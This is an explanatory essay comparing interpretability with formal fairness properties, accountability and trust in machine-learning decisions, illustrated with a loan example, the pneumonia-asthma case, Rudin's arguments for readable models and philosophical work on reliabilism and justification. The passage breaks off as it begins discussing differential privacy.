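# Interpretability versus fairness, accountability and trust: when explanations help and when formal guarantees make them unnecessary

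## What interpretability, fairness, accountability and trust each mean

Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers now make many decisions about people with the help of machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from records of past cases. Some of these models are too complicated for anyone to understand, and a branch of computer science called "interpretability" or "explainable AI" studies that problem. Researchers in the field usually claim that if people can see how a model works, they can make sure it is fair, safe and worthy of trust. How far this is true depends on several ideas that people often confuse with one another.

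Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan because of a model's score. The applicant complains, and a regulator tells the lender to "make the model explainable". People could want at least four different things from that instruction. The applicant may want to know what in the file led to the refusal. A campaign group may suspect that the lender turns down one ethnic group too readily, and good evidence that it does not would satisfy them even without an explanation. The regulator may want somebody at the firm to answer for the refusal and correct it if it was wrong. The loan officer, who has to keep acting on the model's scores, wants to know whether to believe them. An explanation of the model would help the applicant fairly directly, but it is much less obvious how it would help the others.

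Regulators also combine these goals. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind their critical activities. The reasons they give include judging whether outputs are appropriate, catching unlawful discrimination and holding firms to account. They add that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. They also find no agreed definition of what firms must supply. American agencies define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD defines it as easily understood information for the people affected by the outcome. A lender could meet the American definition with a technical document that would be useless to the applicant.

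### Four ideas and what each belongs to

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls this person the judge and accepts that interpretability is a matter of opinion, so two judges may disagree about the same model.

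*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) showed that "interpretability" also covers more than one kind of understanding. Strictly, a model is interpretable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time, but a looser definition requires only that each part have a plain meaning. The type of model doesn't determine whether it meets either definition, since a large decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts that look easy to understand can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

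A model can be fully disclosed and still be hard to understand. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that listing a neural network's parameters and operations always gives a complete account of it. For ResNet, a well-known image classifier, that list would include about 50 million learned numbers and ten billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that such an account is still an explanation, and that its complexity only makes it harder to understand. In their view, interpreting means turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

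Different readers also ask different questions. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality's AI recruitment tool before it went into use. A rejected candidate asks why, a recruiter asks where the scores came from, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. The paper therefore treats transparency as a relation between a system and the questions that someone in a given role may legitimately ask. Before an answer can be presented clearly, it has to exist somewhere in the decision process, or no explanation of it can be true. In the lender's case, the model may produce only a score, while a committee sets the cut-off below which the firm refuses. An explanation of the model alone would then leave out the cut-off, which is part of why the applicant got no loan.

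Fairness is a property of decisions, or of the way someone reaches them. A fully interpretable rule can be grossly unfair, as "Refuse everyone in group B" is, and a model that nobody can read might still treat the two groups alike. Law and ethics usually start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision may not lawfully or fairly depend. Deleting that attribute from the data is not enough, because a proxy feature, such as a postcode, may carry much of the same information. Leblanc writes that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee", because reading a model shows exactly how it handles innocent-looking inputs, but the links between those inputs and the protected attribute may be numerous and unknown.

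Unfairness can also enter before the model computes anything. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, and two people with identical histories may get different bail decisions by chance. Explaining the model's calculations would not reveal these errors, though a model with fewer inputs would leave fewer entries to mistype, which is part of Rudin's case for simple models. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that explanation methods can in principle help uncover direct discrimination but cannot address many other aspects of fairness, including how someone framed the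 problem, where the data came from and whom the data leave out.

Accountability is an arrangement in which an institution, or the people who act for it, must answer to others for a decision and can face consequences for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take the core of this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He describes an actor with an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. Any such arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For the refused loan, the actor might be the lender's head of credit or the company that sold it the model, and the forum might be a court, an ombudsman or the regulator. Cooper and colleagues warn that computer systems make these roles hard to assign,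 because many people build the system and everyone can blame the computer. Proponents of Bovens's scheme hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. That seems right, because a lender that sent every refused applicant a flawless explanation would still not be accountable if no one had the power to make it reconsider.

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on the system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction and agree that both vary with the task. For example, a loan officer might sensibly trust a score for car loans but not for mortgages. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, finds that trustworthiness is a contested notion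 with competing technical, psychological, ethical and societal interpretations. Some would apply the word "trust" only to people. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad consensus that people rely on artefacts, but no such consensus that they can trust them.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in a model as believing that it will keep a particular "contract", meaning a stated expectation about its behaviour, and accepting the risk that it will not. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults. The applicant risks being refused a deserved loan or charged a higher interest rate, so the two may trust or distrust the same model for different reasons. Trust is warranted if it exists because the system is reliable for the task and would fall if the system were not. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi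 and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust does not change, it was based on something other than reliability, such as an attractive interface. By this definition, people can have unwarranted trust even in a reliable model, in which case they avoid harm only by luck.

### Models people can read, and explanations made afterwards

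A lender required to explain its model can switch to an inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a points table, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. Alternatively, it can keep a complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterward. Many writers call the first "interpretable" and the second "explainable", though usage varies widely.

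Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models for high-stakes decisions. Against the usual objection that they predict less well, Rudin argues that the difference is often negligible when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or age. For example, a learning algorithm found a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin concedes that images are a harder case.

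Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful, meaning that they do not completely match what the model computes. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. Because criminal history and age correlate with race in Rudin's data, an explanation method could reproduce a model's predictions quite well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even if the model never uses race.

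Three post-hoc methods come up constantly in these debates.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model near one case. It generates many altered versions of the applicant's file, runs each through the original model, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the real file most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the original model only for files similar to this applicant's.

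SHAP, described by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, assigns each input a share of the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one applicant. It starts from the average, adds what is known about the applicant one input at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because the order can affect these changes, it averages them over every possible order. The shares add up exactly to the gap, so if the average predicted chance of repayment is 50% and this applicant's is 30%, SHAP might assign −15 percentage points to income, −8 to late payments and +3 to years in the same job.

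A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Several different changes may each have reversed a refusal, and the most useful may be one that the applicant can make.

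Rudin's objection does not apply equally to all three. Anyone with access to the lender's model can enter £45,000 and see whether the decision changes, so the counterfactual is either true or false of the model, however much it leaves out. LIME's weights cannot be given a yes-or-no check like this. Ribeiro and colleagues say that if the model is highly irregular even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which an insurer might deploy a complex model only together with a tool such as LIME or Shapley values (which SHAP computes), provided that it recognises their limits.

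### Properties, specifications and certificates

The campaign group, by contrast, wanted to know whether the lender treats people fairly. One can try to write that requirement as a formal property, which is a mathematical condition that a model or procedure either meets or fails, and then check it. An example is "The approval rates of the two groups differ by no more than five percentage points", though this is only one of several rival ways to put fairness into numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that fairness and privacy researchers have formalised their criteria in this way and made rigorous progress without needing interpretability. Formal properties can also be combined with interpretability. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) sets out formal definitions of causality, fairness and privacy for models that people can also read.

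A specification is a complete written statement of what a system must do. The lender's might include the five-point limit, a minimum chance of repayment, a ban on using ethnicity, a deadline for decisions, a right of appeal, and everything else that matters. Whether anyone can complete such a list is one of the main disputes.

A certificate is checkable evidence, from a proof or a statistical test, that a system has a stated formal property. An auditor might draw a random sample of the lender's decisions and show, at a stated level of confidence, that the gap in approval rates is below five percentage points. Jacovi and colleagues describe a similar test on two large collections of people of different races, which could give a user grounds to trust a model not to discriminate by race. The auditor does not need to understand how the model works to run either test.

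### Two thousand loan applicants

An invented example helps compare these approaches. A lender receives loan applications from 1,000 people in group A, of whom 600 would repay, and from 1,000 people in group B, of whom 400 would repay. Group membership is a protected attribute. The lender doesn't know in advance who would repay, so it uses a model that computes a score from each applicant's income, postcode and payment records. The postcode may well act as a proxy feature for the group.

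A real lender never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. The example includes this information for every applicant, so readers can check any lending rule against it. It leaves open why the two groups differ. Members of group B may have lower incomes because of past discrimination, or the lender's advertising may have reached different sorts of people in each group. What a reader considers fair may well depend on the reason.

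One view is that the regulator was right to ask for an explanation, because nobody can write down everything a good lending system must do, and people who can see the reasons for a model's decisions may catch what the written goal missed. A rival view is that the lender should state its goal as a formal property and let someone check directly whether the model has it, however the model works inside. A third view is that the lender owes an explanation to the people it refuses, even if its model passes every check.

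## The case for explanations when a goal cannot be fully written down

Doshi-Velez and Kim make the best-known argument that explanations can stand in for an unfinished specification. They note that people want a system to be safe or free of discrimination, for example, as well as accurate. Engineers can measure accuracy, so they can train a model to improve it and then test whether they succeeded. Many of the other aims have no complete measure. Nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car ought to pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Engineers cannot train a model towards a goal they cannot state, or test for it, but people can still look at the model's reasons and judge whether they are sound.

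That last step assumes that people will recognise a bad reason when they see one, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. This is often plausible. For example, a lender might not think to include "do not mark people down for applying at night" in its requirements, but a loan officer who saw a model doing this would probably object.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" to mean the gap between the goal people have and the goal they have written down, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and allow for that. Incompleteness means that something is missing from the problem itself, which biases the result by an amount nobody has measured. More data of the same kind will not help, because a lender with a badly chosen goal, for example, would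 only pursue that goal more precisely.

They give five scenarios in which this happens:

- **Scientific understanding.** A researcher wants knowledge, but there is no formula for knowledge that a program could maximise, so the researcher asks for explanations instead.
- **Safety.** Engineers can almost never test a complex system from end to end, because they cannot list all the situations in which it might fail.
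- **Ethics.** A lender may want a "fair" model but hold an idea of fairness too abstract to encode. It may also overlook some biases entirely. Nobody set out to build gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which programs represent words, and people noticed it only afterwards.
- **Mismatched objectives.** The system pursues a stand-in for the real aim, such as a clinical program that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
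- **Trade-offs.** Two well-defined goals compete, such as privacy and prediction quality, and people may have to settle the balance case by case.

Some of these fit the argument better than others. In the trade-off scenario both goals are already on paper, and a table of how much privacy each gain in accuracy costs would probably help more than an explanation of the model. The safety scenario is partly about the labour of testing, since "do not hit pedestrians" is easy to state and hard to check. Ethics and mismatched objectives are the clearest cases, because there the written goal itself is wrong or unfinished. (Language models, which people ask to do almost anything, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

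Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems need no explanation. Advertising servers, postcode sorters and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all work without anyone asking for their reasons. For some such systems, a bad result has no serious consequences. Others have been studied and tested in real use so thoroughly that people trust them despite their imperfections. Collision avoidance is a matter of life and death, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. Another exception is the work on privacy and fairness already mentioned, where researchers have formal definitions such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what outputs can reveal about any one person. Including fairness here is in slight tension with their ethics scenario, where a "fair" loan model is an example of a goal that cannot be fully written down. The two are compatible only if the formal definitions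 capture some of what people mean by fairness but not all of it.

Lipton had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by looking at how researchers score models. The usual scores need only the model's predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those scores omit. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can usually train a model directly only for productivity. Lipton's argument also covers goals that are clear but for which past data are a poor guide. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. A credit model that did well on old records may therefore do worse once borrowers learn what raises their scores.

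### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example of a fault that people found by reading a model comes from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

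The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals considered pneumonia so dangerous for asthmatic patients that they usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered their risk.

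The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma problem, but they worried that they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single weight that they could see and change.

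Testing the networks on records held out from training could not have exposed the fault. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care but 20% would die if doctors sent them home (the figures are invented). The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so about 5% of the asthmatic patients among them would have died too. A model that predicts 5% would score very well on this test, and correcting it to 20% would lower its score. Researchers can use the records to estimate P(death | patient, usual care), but the admission decision depends on P(death | patient, sent home), which they cannot observe however they divide the records. A randomised trial could measure it, but only by sending endangered patients home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

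The asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses of the model. In the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen under usual care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that people can read in pieces:

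log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve, or a coloured map for a pair of inputs, that shows how many points the input adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or random forests (0.846), which average many decision trees.

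The asthma term was negative again, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original study had not noticed those two, which may have the same cause as the asthma term. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero. The model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86, but they could not tell whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the jump was an accident of the data. Reading a model works best when the reader already knows what to expect, and although doctors knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, nobody had comparable knowledge about how risk changes at 86.

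### Turning the discovery into a constraint

Once somebody has found the asthma fault, it is easy to write down as a formal property. For every patient,

predicted risk with asthma ≥ predicted risk for the same patient without asthma.

Checking this takes one comparison in an additive model with no paired terms for asthma. Engineers can also build such a rule into the training of other kinds of model. Rudin lists monotonicity, the requirement that a prediction never fall as a given input rises, among the constraints that designers can impose. Once the rule is built in, nobody has to read the model to look for this fault.

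The constraint leaves some errors uncorrected. A model that ignores asthma satisfies it, although asthmatic patients are in much greater danger than others if they stay at home, and the records do not show how much greater. The pattern could also return through another of the 46 inputs, such as wheezing, if a model treats asthmatic patients as safe because they wheeze. Deleting a suspect input may only push its effect into others, which is probably why Caruana insists that designers keep the input in the model and repair its term. The constraint also does not address similar patterns for chest pain or lung disease, which someone would first have to notice.

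*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce a sex disparity in heart-attack screening, both by editing a readable model and by changing cut-offs. The readable model identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex cut the gap, averaged over five runs, from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3, and also adjusting each group's baseline cut it to 1.0. Reading the model showed where the disparity came from, including interactions of sex with age, general health and smoking. But setting a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the gap to 1.3 points, and did about as well on an opaque model. The researchers could reduce the disparity this way without interpreting the model because they had already expressed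 it as a number.

It is also unclear from the pneumonia case whether the model in use has to be readable. The 1990s researchers found the asthma rule in one model and drew conclusions about another. A hospital could do this deliberately by reading a simple model to find faults in the data, then constraining a more accurate opaque model to correct for them. The hospital would still miss any fault that only the opaque model had learned, a risk the original team refused to take.

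### Rudin's case and the cost in accuracy

One of Rudin's arguments for readable models follows from incompleteness. Judges often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS, the re-arrest score, does not account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the charge themselves, and many may not know this. A readable model would let them see the omission.

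Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, particularly for data in meaningful columns. This is the usual objection to readable models, and it matters in medicine and lending, where a less accurate model also harms people. Rudin also argues that understanding a model can improve its accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most, while interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again produced significant gains.

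Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Take every possible model whose accuracy is close to the best, a collection known as the "Rashomon set". With limited data, many very different models may qualify, and the larger and more varied the collection, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and finding the simple model can be hard. One method searches for the rule list that minimises

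share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be very demanding, and many firms have no one trained to run them. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work the extra effort is a smaller burden than a flawed model. She suggests forbidding black boxes where an equally accurate readable model exists or, more mildly, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task.

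Recent evidence supports Rudin on many datasets but not all. In the heart-attack study of 442,067 people, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models. The readable one, an explainable boosting machine closely related to Caruana's pneumonia model, had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of the others had 0.844. Removing two inputs that patients acquire only after a diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found a similarly small gap on 24 real datasets, where the explainable boosting machine averaged 0.908 and the best opaque method 0.909.

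*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for predictions from tables of data, is less favourable. It rates methods as chess federations rate players, by how often they beat one another. The tuned explainable boosting machine scored 1,292 and the leader, a neural network, scored 1,569. On the usual chess scale, the leader would win about five comparisons in six. These ratings ignore margins, so a model that always lost narrowly would still rate very poorly. But the benchmark also estimates how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset, and the average shortfall was 14.4% for the explainable boosting machine and 6.4% for the leader.

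Opaque models have since improved. According to *TabAbax* (2026), several "tabular foundation models", which are networks pretrained on many tables, ranked far ahead in October 2026 of the boosted trees that earlier studies used as their standard. One of them, TabFM, scored 1,781, compared with 1,410 for LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. Matching boosted trees therefore no longer means matching the best available model. The heart-attack study included two foundation models, and neither was meaningfully better than the readable model, but both were earlier versions than the current leaders.

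People disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in explainable boosting machines are often too jagged to check meaningfully against expert knowledge. On six datasets, Koike's simpler shapes matched standard additive models and came close to those with paired terms. In the 40-dataset study that included the 24 real datasets, more compact readable models trailed the leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points. Most of the models that tie with black boxes are not the short rule lists or points tables that a loan applicant could follow.

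How much accuracy a readable model loses also depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) places this loss in data where many inputs matter only in combination. Caruana gives the extreme example of predicting whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. No group of digits short of the whole string helps, so a model that adds up separate curves learns nothing. Loan and hospital records are rarely like this, but a lender cannot know in advance how closely its own records resemble this example. It should also try more than one readable method, since testing only one may overstate the loss. For *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. Rudin's milder proposal therefore looks sensible, because it would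 make firms measure the difference in accuracy for each task.

Some researchers would accept slightly less readability to keep a black box's accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive model reached 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the black box came close to matching it, and the paper concludes that users can keep the accuracy and lose little insight. However, it also notes that an explanation spread across forty inputs would score well on this test but be useless in practice.

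### Whether patients should prefer the more accurate model

When a readable model is less accurate, someone has to decide whether its readability is worth the lost accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain why.

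Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that accurate predictions do not by themselves make patients healthier. Doctors have to act on the predictions, and they sometimes reject good advice from a system they find opaque. A slightly less accurate model that they understand and use could save more lives. This argument would fail in any hospital where doctors followed opaque advice just as well. The pneumonia case gives a different answer to London. Aspirin was accepted because it worked in patients, whereas the neural networks had only predicted what happened to patients whose treatment other people had already chosen. London's argument applies to an opaque model that has passed a comparable test in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same exception for well-validated systems.

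Hospitals may be able to use different kinds of model for different patients. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examines kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. Its models predict whether someone on the waiting list will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If the models predict that no one will, staff might offer the kidney out of sequence, which may save it but passes over people with higher priority. On 21,574 test kidneys, a single readable decision tree was right 78.8% of the time and an opaque boosted-tree model 81.5%, a difference of about 580 kidneys.

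Pollack and colleagues let two readable models decide a case only when the 99% confidence interval for the chance of acceptance lay wholly on one side of the cut-off. These models decided 93.5% of cases, and the rest went to the opaque model, which stood in for a human expert. The intervals account for uncertainty but cannot show whether past refusals were medically sensible, because the records contain only what people decided. To check this, the researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the readable rules with published clinical research and recommend which to keep, reverse or send for further review.

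## The case for stating the goal and checking it directly

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether there is a "black box problem" at all. People rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to know, for example, that a decision is justified or that a lender doesn't discriminate, and they assume they have to see inside the model to find out. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* argues that there may be other ways to reach those goals, so it is unhelpful to concentrate on only one (as summarised in Pedeferri 2021, a paper with the same title).

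How a lender describes its problem affects which solutions it considers. If the lender says the problem is that nobody can read the model, it can only make the model readable or explain it. If the lender says the problem is that it may be refusing too many good borrowers from group B, it could also collect better records on group B or move the cut-off, as researchers did in the heart-attack screening study.

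Krishnan also argues that explaining how a model reached its output is different from giving a reason to accept it. If you asked someone why they gave a certain answer, a description of their neurons firing would not satisfy you. Tracing how a neural network processed a refused applicant's file could be just as unhelpful.

Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. The argument also works only if people can state their goal and check it in some other way, which they can't do for many goals if the incompleteness argument is right.

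### Relying on what works

London's defence of opaque medical models applies similar reasoning to accuracy. Cases like aspirin are not rare. Doctors have also prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies patients' moods. London adds that a wrong explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials disproved it. London wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks at which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

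Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, uses an espresso machine as an example. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make you another tomorrow, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

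Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. In their "computational reliabilism", a researcher may believe a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for that:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
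- agreement between models built in different ways, such as two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy
- a history of success and failure with similar methods
- expert knowledge, which they consider fairly weak evidence by itself

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for relying on a particular test, and then for relying on whatever supports that test. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

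Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a good test score is not enough to establish reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just memorisation. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no scientific account connecting these with the shape of a face. Durán therefore counts sound use of scientific concepts and scrutiny by other researchers as evidence of reliability, alongside technical performance.

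This means reliabilism does not have to endorse the face classifier, but it also weakens the contrast with interpretability, because checking whether a program uses scientific concepts soundly is close to asking how it works. Still, knowing what the labels mean and where the photographs came from is enough to reject the classifier without reading the network's weights.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

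Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. Their argument depends on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants the transfusion service to test him for a disease he may have caught. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

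Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot, because they build a simpler model after the fact. The results are not good normative reasons either, since a technical approximation does not reliably pick out what matters morally. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make doctors and the system more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. If so, motivating and normative reasons are harder to separate in practice than Babic and colleagues suggest.

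They model justification on an American appeal court, which reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what actually moved the judge. They allow an exception if there is evidence that the judge took a bribe. A similar exception seems necessary in lending. Suppose a lender refused everyone in group B, then searched each file for a respectable reason, such as a late payment, that it had overlooked in applicants from group A. Each refusal might look justified on paper, but the lender would still be discriminating. Judging a justification sometimes requires knowing how the decision was made, or at least how the lender treats similar applicants.

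The paper's main example is a hypothetical queue for donated kidneys. A patient called Tom is low in the queue and asks why. A justification might compare him with other patients on need, chance of a successful transplant and years of healthy life gained. It might also include a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences. The queue has 100 patients. The first 50 places go to White patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57.

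Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify putting all 50 White patients first, although someone might try by saying that the order was random. They think a lottery could be acceptable for urgent vaccines but would ordinarily be wrong for organs. In a real hospital, the claim of randomness would also be easy to test without seeing the algorithm, because a random order would produce this result only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

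Outcomes alone cannot always show whether a rule is fair. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it probably is not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness more often in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same either way, so someone has to investigate the measure itself. An explanation of the model might not help much, because a low sickness score could be the true reason for a refusal even if the score were wrong.

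Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust in it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

The example proves their point, but it is also a good argument for interpretability. People who read the algorithm would find the rule about cars and rightly stop trusting the algorithm. If an opaque model contained the same rule, they would probably go on trusting it. A direct check would find the rule only if someone thought to compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else, and an auditor with a list of protected attributes would have no reason to do so. Babic and colleagues themselves favour readable models for critical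 decisions where such models work, but they object that readable models are hard to build for images, text and other complicated data.

### Testing a model without looking inside

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim: being able to run a black-box model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as a belief that a model will keep a contract. The contract specifies the kinds of case the model will face, the tasks on which people will judge it, and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then

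P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour).

A loan officer who can run the model at will can test it on as many applicants as necessary. Shen points out that this works better for a program than for a person, because a program gives the same output every time if the input and any random numbers are the same. When nobody has suitable test cases, people have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, which may include mathematical proofs. Shen accepts that interpretability can help here, since it can reduce the data people need and can work even when the contract is not fully specified. But Shen would rather people work harder to make ethical requirements measurable than give up and rely on interpretation.

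This may suit the loan officer, but the refused applicant usually cannot run the lender's model. Shen separates trust in a model from trust in whoever uses it, and the applicant needs both.

### Differential privacy

Privacy is the clearest case in which a formal property can replace inspecting how a system works. Suppose a lender wants to know how many of its borrowers have ever used an illegal moneylender. Many won't admit it if the lender could hold the answer against them.

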